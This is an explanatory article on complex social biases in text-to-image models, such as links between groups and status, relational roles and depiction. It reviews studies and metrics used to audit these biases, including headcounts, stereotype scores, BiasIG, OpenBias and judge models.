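# Complex social biases in text-to-image generation and why changing the prompt often fails to remove them

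## How does an image generator fill in what a prompt leaves out?

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, an openly documented model from 2022, and OpenAI's DALL·E series made the technology popular, and it is now part of everyday software. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the company's November announcement of its latest image model. Google switched its image app, Google Pics, to a newer model called Nano Banana 2.1 the same month, according to Gangwar's *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (2026).

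The people in generated images often fit stereotypes that the prompt never mentioned. When Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for the face of a terrorist, it produced brown faces with dark hair and beards (*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, 2022). Some social biases of this kind affect only how often a group appears. Others associate a group with danger, poverty or low rank, and rewording the prompt often fails to remove these associations.

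### From six words to a picture

In many commercial products, a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, rewrites the user's prompt before the image generator receives it. OpenAI tells developers that its main language model will "automatically revise your prompt for improved performance", and it returns the revised text in a separate field where it can be checked. If the prompt is "a doctor talking to a patient", the rewrite might describe the doctor as a middle-aged man in a white coat and place the scene in a bright consulting room. The generator then treats "middle-aged man" as if the user had asked for it.

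The text encoder turns the prompt into the numbers that steer image generation. Stable Diffusion's encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. Words that tend to accompany similar pictures get similar numbers, so the numbers for "doctor" already reflect the pictures whose captions used the word.

The image starts as random noise, like the static on an old television. A number called the seed determines that noise. Running the same model with the same prompt, settings and seed gives the same image, while a new seed gives a different doctor and a different patient. Researchers can run one prompt with many seeds to find out how varied the model's doctors are, or they can hold the seed fixed, change one word of the prompt and compare the two images.

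Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a type of system that turns noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. During training, the developers add noise to millions of captioned pictures, and the network learns to estimate the added noise. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program subtracts part of it, and the cycle repeats a few dozen times. Early steps set the large shapes, such as two figures with one of them standing, and later steps sharpen faces, fabric and light. Stable Diffusion performs these steps on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

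At each step the program also applies guidance, which pushes the image harder towards the prompt than the network's plain prediction would. Without guidance, images tend to match the prompt only loosely. But strong guidance makes the images for a given prompt more alike.

Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical*, a study of bias in newer image models, write this chain as two formulas:

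e = f(u; s)

x = g(e, ε)

Here u is the user's prompt and s is a set of standing instructions from the developer, which only some systems have. The text-processing part f turns them into the numbers e, and the image generator g combines e with the noise ε to make the image x. An ordinary user of a commercial product controls only u. The noise isn't biased toward any group, so if the doctors are still mostly male over hundreds of seeds, the bias must come from the prompt, the developer's instructions, or what f and g learned in training.

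### What changed when language models took over the prompt

Stable Diffusion's encoder was small and could take in only a few dozen words. Several newer systems use a full language model instead. Qwen-Image, for instance, uses Qwen2.5-VL, which accepts both text and images. Developers give these models a system prompt (s in the formula), which contains standing instructions for interpreting and enriching whatever the user types. The encoder can therefore elaborate on a prompt even without a separate rewriting step.

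OpenAI and Google have put image generation inside their general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator as "embedded natively, deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o. OpenAI says this generator is autoregressive, according to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*, meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before, much as a language model builds a sentence. For GPT Image 2, released in April 2026, OpenAI declined to say whether it uses diffusion, autoregression or a mixture, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), lists the base model as Gemini 3 Flash, which handles text, images, audio and video, but gives no architectural details of its own. The step-by-step account above is therefore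 reliable for open models such as Stable Diffusion, but at best a rough guide to the closed ones.

These newer systems can also plan before they draw. GPT Image 2 has a thinking mode that can search the web and, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), turns "a basic prompt into a well-researched and thought-through final image". In the current version, GPT-Image-2.6, developers can set how much the model plans. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* illustrates the setting with a paper-cut picture of a football team celebrating a championship in a packed stadium. The trophy had a crown on it when the model planned little. When it planned more, the trophy had a laurel wreath and crests appeared on the shirts. At the highest setting, the large sign moved from in front of the team into the stands. The prompt doesn't mention a crown, wreath, crests or sign. Some of the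 differences between settings may be chance, since OpenAI shows only one image for each.

### Why something always has to be filled in

An image generator has to fill in many details that the prompt leaves out. "A doctor talking to a patient" specifies two people, their roles and one activity. The picture must also show each person's apparent age, skin, hair, build and clothes, and whether one is standing over the other. It also needs a room, with furniture and lighting that make it look well funded or shabby. This gap between what the prompt states and what the image must contain is called underspecification, and it remains because no prompt of ordinary length specifies every detail.

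Image generators are useful in large part because they fill in details that few users want to describe. For example, OpenAI's guide includes a prompt for a realistic crowd scene in Bethel, New York, on August 16, 1969. The prompt doesn't mention the Woodstock festival, which was taking place there that day, but a good model adds it, along with a stage and suitable clothes. The same ability leads a model to show a particular sort of person when asked for a "doctor", and users have no easy way to prevent that without also losing the useful inferences.

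An image generator fills in missing details using patterns learned from its training data. Bianchi and colleagues describe the datasets behind the early models as huge collections of images and text from the web, mostly in English and known to contain stereotypes. OpenAI is less specific about its recent models. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers, and mentions filters for personal information and for harmful or sensitive content. It gives no figures on who appears in the training images or in what roles, so outsiders have to infer the patterns from the generated images.

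### Defaults, skew and amplification

A model's default is whatever it draws for an attribute that the prompt leaves open. Defaults can involve objects and places as well as people. In the policy brief *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) report that when prompts did not name a continent, 99% of the front doors Stable Diffusion drew were North American in style, as were 96% of the kitchens and all of the backyards.

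To measure a default, researchers use a neutral prompt, one that does not state the attribute they are testing. "A botanist" is neutral about gender, age and ethnicity. "A male computer programmer" specifies gender but is still neutral about age and ethnicity, and Park and colleagues score it on that basis. A neutral prompt does not guarantee a neutral result. When Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for the face of "a person cleaning", all the faces had stereotypically feminine features.

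Demographic skew is the difference between how often a group appears in the images and a chosen baseline. If 80 of 100 pictures of a doctor show men, the skew is 30 percentage points relative to an equal split, but 20 points relative to a workforce that is 60% male. The right baseline depends on whether the pictures ought to match the world as it is or give each group the same share, which measurement cannot determine.

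Park and colleagues chose an even spread as their baseline and compared eight recent models, four that process the prompt with a language model and four that use older kinds of encoder. They wrote 1,024 prompts, from bare job titles to long descriptions, and made ten images for each. A judge model (a vision-language model that labels generated images) recorded the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people shown. The group with language models had the higher average skew at every level of prompt detail, and Qwen-Image had the highest of all eight models. The language-model group also followed prompts more closely. This comparison alone cannot show that the language model causes the higher skew, since the eight systems also differ in size and training data.

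A second test kept the model the same and removed only the system prompt. The numbers representing neutral job titles were then less strongly linked to gender, but stayed about as close to the original meaning. The researchers also converted those numbers back into text. With the system prompt in place, the text often contained gendered words that no user had typed, and its demographic details matched the finished images 64% of the time. Part of the filling-in therefore seems to happen before any drawing starts, though the image generator could still contribute substantially with defaults of its own.

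The study also found that when a prompt named a single trait, the images were more skewed on the remaining traits than when the prompt gave only a job title. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced images of white women with blonde hair.

Stereotype amplification occurs when a model links a group to a role more strongly than the link occurs in the world or in the training data. This is a stronger finding than a departure from an even split. Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 faces for each of ten occupations and compared them with US labour statistics. Of real software developers, 56% identified as white, but 99% of the generated ones were classified as white. Women were a slight majority of real flight attendants and 100% of the generated ones. The comparison is rough because a classifier judged the images by appearance, while the workers in the survey described themselves.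 Classifier error could plausibly explain a few points of the gap for software developers, but hardly all 43. A generator that always draws the most common case would turn even a slight majority, such as women among flight attendants, into 100% of the images, so amplification can arise without an extreme pattern in the data.

### Two kinds of harm

Fairness researchers distinguish two kinds of harm that such images can cause. Representational harm lies in how a group is portrayed, so a demeaning image counts as harm even if no one acts on it. For example, Bianchi and colleagues describe in the policy brief how Stable Diffusion drew shiny new cars for "an American man with his car" and broken-down ones for Ethiopian and Iraqi men. Allocational harm is the loss of jobs, money or services. It would occur if, say, seeing hundreds of such pictures led a manager to pass over an Ethiopian applicant.

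One kind of harm can lead to the other. The policy brief warns that widespread stereotypes can limit people's opportunities, and that fear of confirming a stereotype can lower a person's performance. These effects depend on how people respond to the images, and showing them requires separate evidence. The psychology studies that Bianchi and colleagues cite on exposure to stereotypical images date from 1987 to 2008, long before people could generate images on a large scale.

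If bias enters through what a prompt leaves out, users and companies can try to reduce it by specifying more. A user can ask for a woman doctor, or the company can add a request for diversity behind the scenes. Either change can alter who appears in the picture, but it may not affect who stands and who sits, whose clothes look expensive, or who seems to be in charge. Why do a model's links between social groups and status, worth, danger or normality so often persist when the prompt changes, and do changes inside the model work any better?

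## What makes a social bias complex rather than a skewed headcount?

A company could make a model draw as many Black people as white people, yet most of the poor people the model draws could still be Black. Bianchi and colleagues described "complex biases" of this sort in Stable Diffusion. Their study first appeared in 2022 and came out at a fairness conference in 2023. It relied mainly on example images and close description, because the models were new and researchers had little theory of how the models behaved.

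A complex bias is a link in a model's images between a social group and status, worth, danger or normality that would remain even if every group appeared equally often. Suppose a model generates 100 pictures of Black people and 100 of white people, and 80 of the Black people and 20 of the white people look poor. Demographic skew concerns P(group), the share of pictures that show each group. This example has no skew relative to an equal split. The complex bias is in P(poor | group), the share of each group's pictures that show poverty, which is four times as high for Black people (80%) as for white people (20%).

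A difference in how often an attribute appears in images of different groups is a complex bias only if the attribute bears on status, worth, danger or normality. Generated men have beards more often than generated women do, for example, and few people would object. Deciding which attributes meet this condition requires some theory of how pictures affect a society.

### The 2022 tests on Stable Diffusion

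Bianchi and colleagues began with prompts that named no race, gender or nationality. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with "A photo of the face of", followed by one of ten descriptions or ten occupations, and made 100 images for each prompt. Other wordings gave similar results.

For the prompt "an attractive person", the model generated faces with blue eyes, pale skin or long, straight hair. For "an exotic person", it generated people with darker skin and non-European adornment. The prompts "a poor person", "a thug" and "a person stealing" produced dark-skinned faces with features that the researchers read as stereotypically Black. "An illegal person" produced a brown face, which the researchers connected with American ideas about Latin American immigrants. They printed a random sample of the images, so they probably didn't pick only the worst.

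Some of these prompts have no good answer, because nobody can tell from a face that someone is poor. Bianchi and colleagues consider the request itself harmful. Still, a model that didn't link poverty with race would presumably vary the race of the people it showed from one image to the next.

To compare the generated workers with US labour statistics, the researchers labelled the faces by race and gender using CLIP, a model that converts images and text into numbers. They averaged CLIP's numbers for photographs of people in each self-reported race and gender group, then gave each generated face the label of the nearest average. By this measure, every nurse and housekeeper was female, and nearly every software developer was white.

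The results for chefs and cooks are harder to explain as exaggerated headcounts. In the US data, a larger share of cooks than of chefs identify as white, and chefs earn nearly twice as much. But Stable Diffusion drew most chefs as white and most cooks as non-white. If the model only exaggerated the majority in each job, cooks should have been at least as white as chefs. Prestige, or something that accompanies it in the training pictures, seems to have a separate effect. This is only one pair of jobs, though, and CLIP compares whole images, so a chef's uniform could have affected the race label.

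A similar method showed that Stable Diffusion's front doors and kitchens looked North American by default. The researchers prompted for each object without a place, then with "in North America", "in Asia" and "in Africa", and checked which continent's average was closest to the images without a place. The comparison uses only the model's own images, so it shows that "a front door" and "a front door in North America" produce nearly the same picture, but not whether either resembles real doors. The African versions differed most, and the researchers saw signs of poverty in them. They relate the result to what sociologists call the "view from nowhere", a particular point of view that passes for a neutral one.

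These tests are now old, but newer models also have stereotyped defaults. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,831 neutral prompts around stereotypes from two older tests of language models. A judge model scored the resulting images for stereotyping from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana 2, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3 all averaged above 3, with GPT Image 2 highest at 3.49. When the prompt described a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom, all four generated a white couple. The scores don't show how common such defaults are in everyday use, because the researchers kept only prompts for which Qwen-Image's output had already leaned towards the stereotype. According to one judge model, this was true of about a third of the original 4,705 candidates.

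### Kinds of complex bias

The simplest kind of complex bias links a trait to a group. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) tested DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion with prompts about personality. Words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "rational", mostly produced images of men. Words for warmth, such as "affectionate" and "sensitive", were most strongly associated with women. A model could draw equal numbers of men and women overall and still link these traits to gender.

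Relational bias concerns how people in the same image relate to each other, such as who leads and who serves. When Bianchi and colleagues prompted DALL·E with "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the woman appeared to be listening to someone else. That image would still count as a success in a headcount because it includes a disabled woman.

Depiction bias is a difference in pose, activity, objects, clothing or setting once the prompt has fixed who the person is. It can appear even when each image shows only one person. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) generated male and female veterinarians from the same seed. The man examined the dog, while the woman posed or smiled for the camera. The researchers point out that counting men and women can't reveal this bias, because the user has already specified the gender.

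Sometimes the association appears in the surroundings. Bianchi and colleagues found that the prompt "an Iraqi man" could produce images of war and military force. Naik and Nushi compared pictures of an "Office in Ethiopia" from two generators with image search results, and both generators made the country look much poorer. The search results show that photographs of better-equipped Ethiopian offices were available online.

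A model can also have one culture as its default. Naik and Nushi prompted for everyday things such as parks, food and weddings, with and without the name of a country. The pictures generated without a country name were mostly most similar to those for the United States and Germany, while those for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea were among the least similar. This bias affects what users have to specify, because a Nigerian user has to add the country to get a familiar wedding, while an American user can just type "a wedding".

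These kinds often overlap, and a single photograph may not reveal them. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models produce photos, storyboards and comics. On average, 25.9% of the proprietary models' photos were biased, and the rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Bias in photos mostly appeared as small visual cues. In storyboards and comics it was more explicit, and appeared in the order of events, where the characters stood and how the story ended. A model could include one person from each group in every comic and still always make the person from the same group the culprit.

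### Why power comes into it

Researchers describe such biases as power-laden when differences in the picture reflect differences in who can command, exclude or speak for others. The idea long predates image generators and comes from work on paintings, advertisements and film.

Chakraborty and colleagues open their paper with a line from the art critic John Berger's *Ways of Seeing* (1972): "Men act and women appear." Berger argued that European painters, and later advertisers, presented men through what they could do and women as something to look at. In *Gender Advertisements* (1976), the sociologist Erving Goffman divided this pattern into smaller cues. His categories include "function ranking", in which a man directs a task while a woman assists, and "licensed withdrawal", in which a woman looks away or seems mentally absent from her surroundings. Another, "the ritualization of subordination",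 covers postures that signal deference, such as a bent knee or lowered head. Function ranking corresponds to relational bias, while the other two can appear in a picture of one person.

Berger and Goffman disagreed about where the pattern comes from. Berger held that advertising could create an illusory world, according to *Photography, Advertising and Feminism through the Prism of Erving Goffman’s Gender Advertisements*. Goffman rejected that approach and used the term "hyper-ritualisation" for how advertisements exaggerate gestures people already make in daily life. His account is easier to apply to image generators, which have no product to promote but can learn a pose that recurs in their training pictures and then repeat it more often than people do.

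Black feminist writers focused on how images serve those in power. The sociologist Cheryl Townsend Gilkes introduced the term "controlling images" and Patricia Hill Collins popularised it, according to *staving off and serving up inventions* (2025), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Collins's examples include the "mammy", a devoted Black servant, and the welfare recipient. Collins argues that these figures make poverty and racism look natural, as if they resulted from what Black women are like. The essay treats oppressive images as part of an unjust social structure, not just a reflection of it.

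Collins's theory helps explain what is wrong when a generator produces a hundred dark-skinned faces for the prompt "a poor person". The images make poverty, which results from wages, housing and law, look like a trait of people with dark skin. The theory doesn't fit image generators perfectly, because Collins describes powerful groups that exploit such images, whereas a generator can reproduce one without anyone intending it.

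### What South Asian participants saw

*AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes focus groups in which 36 participants, 15 from Pakistan, 13 from India and 8 from Bangladesh, discussed how text-to-image models depicted their cultures. The participants suggested subjects, the researchers turned them into 120 prompts for four leading models, and the participants then discussed the resulting images. The title adapts a phrase from the cultural theorist Stuart Hall. A regime of representation is a dominant set of images and stories that shapes how others see a group, and often how the group sees itself. Orientalism, the Western tradition of portraying Asia as backward, passive and exotic, is an example.

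Some images failed to show the subject at all. A prompt for "Heer Ranjha", a love story from rural Punjab, produced a lone man who looked to one participant like a North Indian monarch. The models could imitate Monet and Picasso, but not major painters from the region such as Zainul Abedin or Sadequain. These failures are partly due to gaps in the models' knowledge, and on their own they would be closer to poor service than to a complex bias.

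Other failures involved a ranking of cultures. The prompt "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches, while "South Asia" produced images of India. Prompts about Bangladesh produced Hindi text, and a prompt for the Bangladesh Liberation War produced men in turbans who looked to one participant like Indian soldiers. Within India, participants saw mostly upper-caste, northern and Hindu subjects. The dominant outside culture therefore depended on the participant's own background. An Indian participant could object to the Western view of India, while a Bangladeshi participant objected to India standing in for Bangladesh.

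Participants also recognised familiar tropes. The prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar" produced dusty streets and rickshaws, without the markets, frescoes and old woodwork that one Pakistani participant expected. In the images for "Political protest in Pakistan", every man wore traditional dress, although many Pakistani men wear Western clothes. For "A Dalit family celebrating Diwali in their house", a Dalit academic in the group said the model had drawn an upper-caste celebration. Dalits are people whom higher castes have long treated as untouchable. Because the prompt already specified a Dalit family, showing Dalit families more often would not have corrected this error.

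Qadri and colleagues argue that model outputs become "pernicious" because they amplify existing inequalities of power and dominant ways of knowing a culture. They see this harm as cumulative. A Bangladeshi participant had spent years telling people that she was not Indian, and each wrong picture adds to that work. A Pakistani participant feared that "we stop imagining ourselves to be what we are". The study recorded these experiences and worries but did not measure any change in what people believe. Its participants all spoke English, many were academics, and each prompt came with only four images, so it can show what kinds of failure exist but not how often they happen.

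### Does bias attach to categories or to relations?

Most audits sort people into categories such as woman, Black or Dalit and compare how the model draws them. Singh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Categories of Caste*, argue that this method misses how caste works. Caste ranks people by birth, but in daily life it operates through comparisons, such as who eats with whom, who cleans for whom and who may lead a prayer. British colonial surveys helped turn this shifting order into a fixed administrative list. The researchers say that an audit that puts caste labels into prompts relies on that list and so misses the comparisons.

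If bias attaches to categories, the way a model draws person A depends on A's group and the activity, whereas if it attaches to relations, the drawing of A also depends on who the other person in the image, B, is. A researcher could test this by keeping A's name and the activity fixed, changing B, and checking whether A moves from a chair to the floor. Singh and colleagues made images that could be used for this test by prompting a Gemini model with every pairing of 16 Indian names, but they interpreted the images rather than counting changes. They also made only one image for each pair and prompt, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

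Categories are hard to avoid even in a study of relations. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that names are a kind of category, and suggest that future audits use prompts without names. Qadri and colleagues worry that narrowing "South Asian" to "Indian" and then to "Dalit" can hide inequality inside each smaller group. Yet without any categories, nobody could identify Black software developers in Stable Diffusion's images or say that there were too few of them.

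The category view is enough for a trait such as "intelligent" and for the veterinarian who poses instead of working, but not for the meeting, where the bias is that one person has authority over another. This matters in practice because a company can balance categories by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to prompts, but those words do not determine who is in charge.

Singh and colleagues also consider the objection that their images match reality, since many Dalits do low-status work. They accept that the discrimination is real, but reply that the images present the outcome of exclusion as a characteristic of the person and leave out the people who did the excluding. That is a reason to object even to a statistically accurate image, though it doesn't settle which baseline an audit should use.

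### How much depends on the interpreter?

Much of this evidence consists of researchers' interpretations of images. A sceptic could object that a bench in an open classroom has no social meaning, and that people who study caste or gender will see signs of it everywhere. Singh and colleagues compared their interpretations over three weeks of meetings and then checked them with other members of the team. This helps guard against one person's odd reading, but the whole team could still share a theory that shapes what they see.

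Qadri and colleagues report that interpretations varied with the viewer, and one participant said there would always be the question of "which lens are you using?" Participants from an oppressed caste described the demeaning Dalit images in depth, while others did not. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants noticed how Indian the "South Asian" pictures looked, a point the Indian groups raised less forcefully.

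But this variation can reflect differences in knowledge as well as taste. Someone who has celebrated Diwali in a Dalit home can say which customs are missing from a picture, and others can check that claim. Outsiders may agree that nothing is wrong only because none of them knows what to look for.

It also helps to separate what a picture contains from what it means. Chakraborty and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each image under eight headings, including activity, gaze, clothing and objects. They instructed it to write "the person" and never to infer gender, race, competence or status. They fixed the list of features before comparing men with women, and added measurements from other software, such as counting an object as held only if the software located the person's wrist inside the object's outline. Whether a woman is holding a tool is then a factual question, even if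 people disagree about what the tool signifies. The procedure isn't completely blind to gender, because it is still visible in the image, and the model's own biases could affect what it mentions.

People also agree about many of the meanings. Dai and colleagues asked twelve raters whether each of 100 randomly chosen associations from their benchmark was a real stereotype. Of the 1,200 judgments, 75.9% were yes and only 7.3% were no. The raters also scored images for stereotyping without knowing which prompt had produced them. Images from neutral prompts averaged 3.17 out of 5, much closer to the 3.78 for prompts requesting the stereotype than to the 1.60 for prompts requesting its opposite. So the stereotyped look of the neutral images does not depend on researchers' expectations.

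The sceptic has a stronger case on wealth and class. In the same benchmark, judge models chose which of two contrasting attributes each image showed. When the attributes concerned socioeconomic status, one judge labelled 72% of the neutral images "neither" and another labelled 83% that way. The image generators may have drawn those attributes unclearly, or the judges may have missed them. A claim that an image "looks poor" is more convincing when it is based on a visible detail, such as a broken-down car, than when it is based on a general impression.

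## How are complex biases measured?

Researchers began by counting who appears in generated images. They have since added methods that can detect who does what, how people look while doing it, and biases that researchers didn't specify in advance. The newer methods detect more, but they rely more on interpretation, often by another AI model.

### Counting people against a baseline

A headcount needs a neutral prompt, a large set of images, and a person or program to label whoever appears in them. The result is each group's share of the images, which researchers compare with a target. A standard measure of the gap is the total variation distance:

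D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is group i's share of the images, qᵢ is its share in the target, and Σ adds up the gaps for all groups. D is 0 when the shares match and 1 when they don't overlap. If 80% of the generated doctors are men and the target is 60%, the gap is 0.2 for men and 0.2 for women, so D is 0.2.

Naik and Nushi compared headcounts from generated pictures of 43 occupations with US labour statistics. The share of women was within five percentage points of the real figure for only eight occupations with DALL·E 2 and seven with Stable Diffusion. DALL·E 2 drew no Black workers for 72% of the occupations. The direction of a skew can depend on the model. For the prompt "person", 70% of DALL·E 2's images showed men, while 66% of Stable Diffusion's showed women.

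Headcounts are cheap and easy to repeat, but they leave out everything about a person except group membership.

### Linking groups to roles

Suppose a model makes 100 images of a manager and an assistant, each with one man and one woman, and the man is the manager in 90 of them. D is still 0 against an equal split, because the images contain as many women as men.

The stereotype score detects this pattern. Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, defined it for their Paired Stereotype Test, which asks a model to draw two people with contrasting roles:

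stereotype score = (people who match the stereotype − people who contradict it) / all people

In the 90 images with a male manager, both people match the stereotype, which makes 180 matches. In the other 10, both contradict it, which makes 20 contradictions. The score is (180 − 20) / 200 = 0.80, on a scale from −1 to 1.

When both roles appear equally often, the score is the share of women among assistants minus the share of women among managers, here 90% − 10%. A model that drew only women in both roles would therefore score 0. Something similar happened when Wan and Chang asked DALL·E 3 for one person at a time. Their scores imply that about 75% of the people in stereotypically female jobs looked like women, as did about 65% of those in stereotypically male jobs. The overall score was only 0.10, even though the model drew far more women than men.

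The researcher has to name the stereotype in advance, and someone has to identify each person's role in the image. The score also doesn't measure how people behave in their roles. For example, a woman could count as the manager even if the image shows her taking notes while her male assistant talks.

Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, measured association more broadly, by comparing images for a neutral prompt with images for altered versions of it. For "a philosopher", the altered versions might name a man, a woman or a particular culture. The researchers made 48 images for each version. A vision-language model answered questions about every image, and a program counted the words in the answers. The concept association score (CAS) measures how far two sets of word counts overlap:

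CAS = Σ min(wᵢ, wᵢ′) / Σ max(wᵢ, wᵢ′)

Here wᵢ is how often word i comes up for the neutral prompt, and wᵢ′ is how often it does for the altered one. Suppose the neutral images yield "man" 40 times, "beard" 30 times and "woman" 8 times. If the male version yields "man" 48 times and "beard" 30 times, its CAS is 70/86, or 0.81. If the female version yields only "woman", 48 times, its CAS is 8/118, or 0.07. The neutral philosopher images are therefore much closer to those from the male version. A second score measures how unevenly the CAS values are spread. With only two versions, it's the difference between their CAS values, here about 0.75.

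CAS can detect clothing, expressions and surroundings as well as gender. But it pools the words from all the images made for a prompt, so the counts for "man", "woman" and "clipboard" are the same whichever person is holding the clipboard. It also weights harmless patterns, such as programmers in glasses, the same as harmful ones.

### BiasIG's three scores

*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) combines several of these ideas in a benchmark of 47,040 prompts. The prompts cover 179 occupations, 11 sets of social relations, such as husband and wife, and 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as rich and poor. The researchers tested eight openly available models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and PixArt-Σ. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current products.

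The implicit score is a headcount. It applies to neutral prompts such as "a nurse" and compares the generated shares of each sex, race and age group with real-world shares, using a measure called cosine similarity:

S = ½ (p·q / (|p||q|) + 1)

The formula treats the two lists of shares as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction. Because shares are never negative, S can't fall below 0.5. A model that drew only men would still score about 0.85 against an equal split. The eight models scored from 82.4 (PixArt-Σ) to 89.3 (SDXL) out of 100. These scores are less reassuring than they look because the scale is so compressed. The models were more balanced on sex than on race. Every image PixArt-Σ made for "an attractive person" showed someone young and white.

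The explicit score applies to prompts that name the group, such as "a male nurse", and is the share of images that follow the instruction. The models did best on sex and worse on age, and all of them did poorly on social relations. For instance, they failed to draw an East Asian husband with a white wife but could draw a white husband with an East Asian wife. Models of this generation often mixed up the traits of two people in one image, so a low score for relations isn't necessarily evidence of bias. The difference between the two couples is better evidence, because random mix-ups should affect both about equally.

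The third score, the manifestation factor, matches the definition of a complex bias most closely. It compares a favourable prompt with its unfavourable opposite. The factor falls if a model draws too many white people for both "a rich person" and "a poor person", which Luo and colleagues call "ignorance". It rises if the model draws too many for "rich" and too few for "poor", which they call "discrimination". All eight models scored between 62.5 and 65.7, above the midpoint of 50. These scores suggest that the models learned a link between race and status, because a shortage of Black people in the training data alone would make a model draw too few of them for both prompts.

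BiasIG also shows why measuring one attribute at a time can mislead. SDXL Turbo generated women in 51% of its images of "a tennis player", but in only 22% when the prompt specified a South Asian player. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues introduce BiasConnect, a tool for measuring such interactions, and warn that reducing one bias can make another worse.

### Finding biases nobody listed in advance

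All the scores above except TIBET's start from the researcher's own list of groups and stereotypes. *OpenBias* (2024) replaces the list with suggestions from a language model. The language model reads a set of image captions and proposes biases that might appear, each with a question and a set of possible answers. The image generator then draws the captions, and a vision-language model answers the questions. OpenBias scores how concentrated the answers are:

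severity = 1 + (Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log K

Here pᵢ is the share of images with answer i, and K is the number of possible answers. The severity is 0 when all answers are equally common and 1 when every image has the same answer. For two answers split 90 to 10, the severity is about 0.53.

Language models can miss biases too. TIBET used GPT-3 to propose biases, and Chinchure and colleagues checked its proposals for 100 prompts with human participants. Participants agreed with 90% of the proposals, but GPT-3 had proposed only 54% of the biases they considered relevant. For common social biases, the figure was 87%. Participants chose from ten options per prompt, which combined GPT-3's proposals with some random additions. Relevant biases missing from those ten weren't counted, so the true coverage is probably lower.

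Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MINETHEGAP*, went further and searched for biased prompts. Their program starts with 15 short prompts written by a language model and gives each one a bias score. It keeps the five most biased, has the language model write two altered versions of each, adds five random prompts and repeats. This method is called a genetic algorithm because it resembles selection and mutation in nature.

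To score a prompt, the program makes 15 images and has the language model write 15 more specific versions of the prompt, such as "a female doctor" for "a doctor". CLIP then measures how well each version matches each image. Bias shows up as versions that none of the images match, or images that match none of the versions:

bias score = ½ (A + B) / M

For A, the program finds the best-matching image for each version and takes the fourth lowest of those 15 match values. For B, it does the same with the best-matching version for each image. M is the average match value over all pairs. A lower score means more bias.

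The score tracks known biases fairly well. Its ranking of occupations drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a correlation of 0.72 with the gender imbalance in US labour statistics, where 1 would be a perfect match. OpenBias reached 0.64 on the same test. By this score, Stable Diffusion models were also more biased when guidance was stronger, as expected if guidance makes images more alike.

But much of what the search found has little to do with social groups. Variety was most often missing in the setting. For example, the image model FLUX.1 Schnell always placed a playing dog on grass. The search found that FLUX.1 Schnell drew only male scientists when Cohen and colleagues told the language model to vary gender, race and age, so a human still had to decide which kinds of sameness mattered.

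The creators of one tool usually run the comparisons between these tools, so the results deserve some caution. When Cohen and colleagues gave OpenBias a caption about a person holding a hot dog, it generated questions about the person's gender and age, although the images showed no person. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports that its own tool identified biases with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias.

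### How reliable are judge models?

Most of these tools depend on a judge model, which can answer questions about anything visible in an image, including who appears to be in charge. Judge models make it practical to audit tens of thousands of images, but their errors can affect the results.

Early automated models were poor at labelling images with several people. When Wan and Chang used a model called BLIP to label gender in images of two people, its labels had almost no agreement with human labels, so they mainly used human annotators. Newer models are much better at basic demographic labels. Luo and colleagues tested several models on 1,000 generated images labelled by ten trained annotators. CLIP labelled race correctly in 71.4% of cases and age group in only 37.9%. A newer model, after further training on about 195,000 labelled photographs of faces, reached 98.6% and 95.2%. However,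 the test covered just the main person in each image. Relational bias appears only in scenes with several people, where Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the automated labels are less reliable.

Judges disagree more about stereotypes. Dai and colleagues used two models to judge whether Qwen-Image's pictures for neutral prompts showed the stereotype, its opposite or neither. Qwen3-VL found the stereotype in 52.5% of them and GPT-5.4 in 37.0%. Across all the images in the study, the two models picked opposite attributes only 0.8% of the time, and most disagreements arose because GPT-5.4 answered "neither". They therefore agree well on the direction of a bias but much less on how common it is.

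Dai and colleagues also compared judges' scores with the average ratings of twelve people. For gender, race, profession and age, the correlation was 0.84. For the remaining categories, which included religion, disability and socioeconomic status, it was 0.51 for one judge and 0.60 for the other. People also agreed less with each other on some of these categories, so the lower correlations are partly due to ambiguous images.

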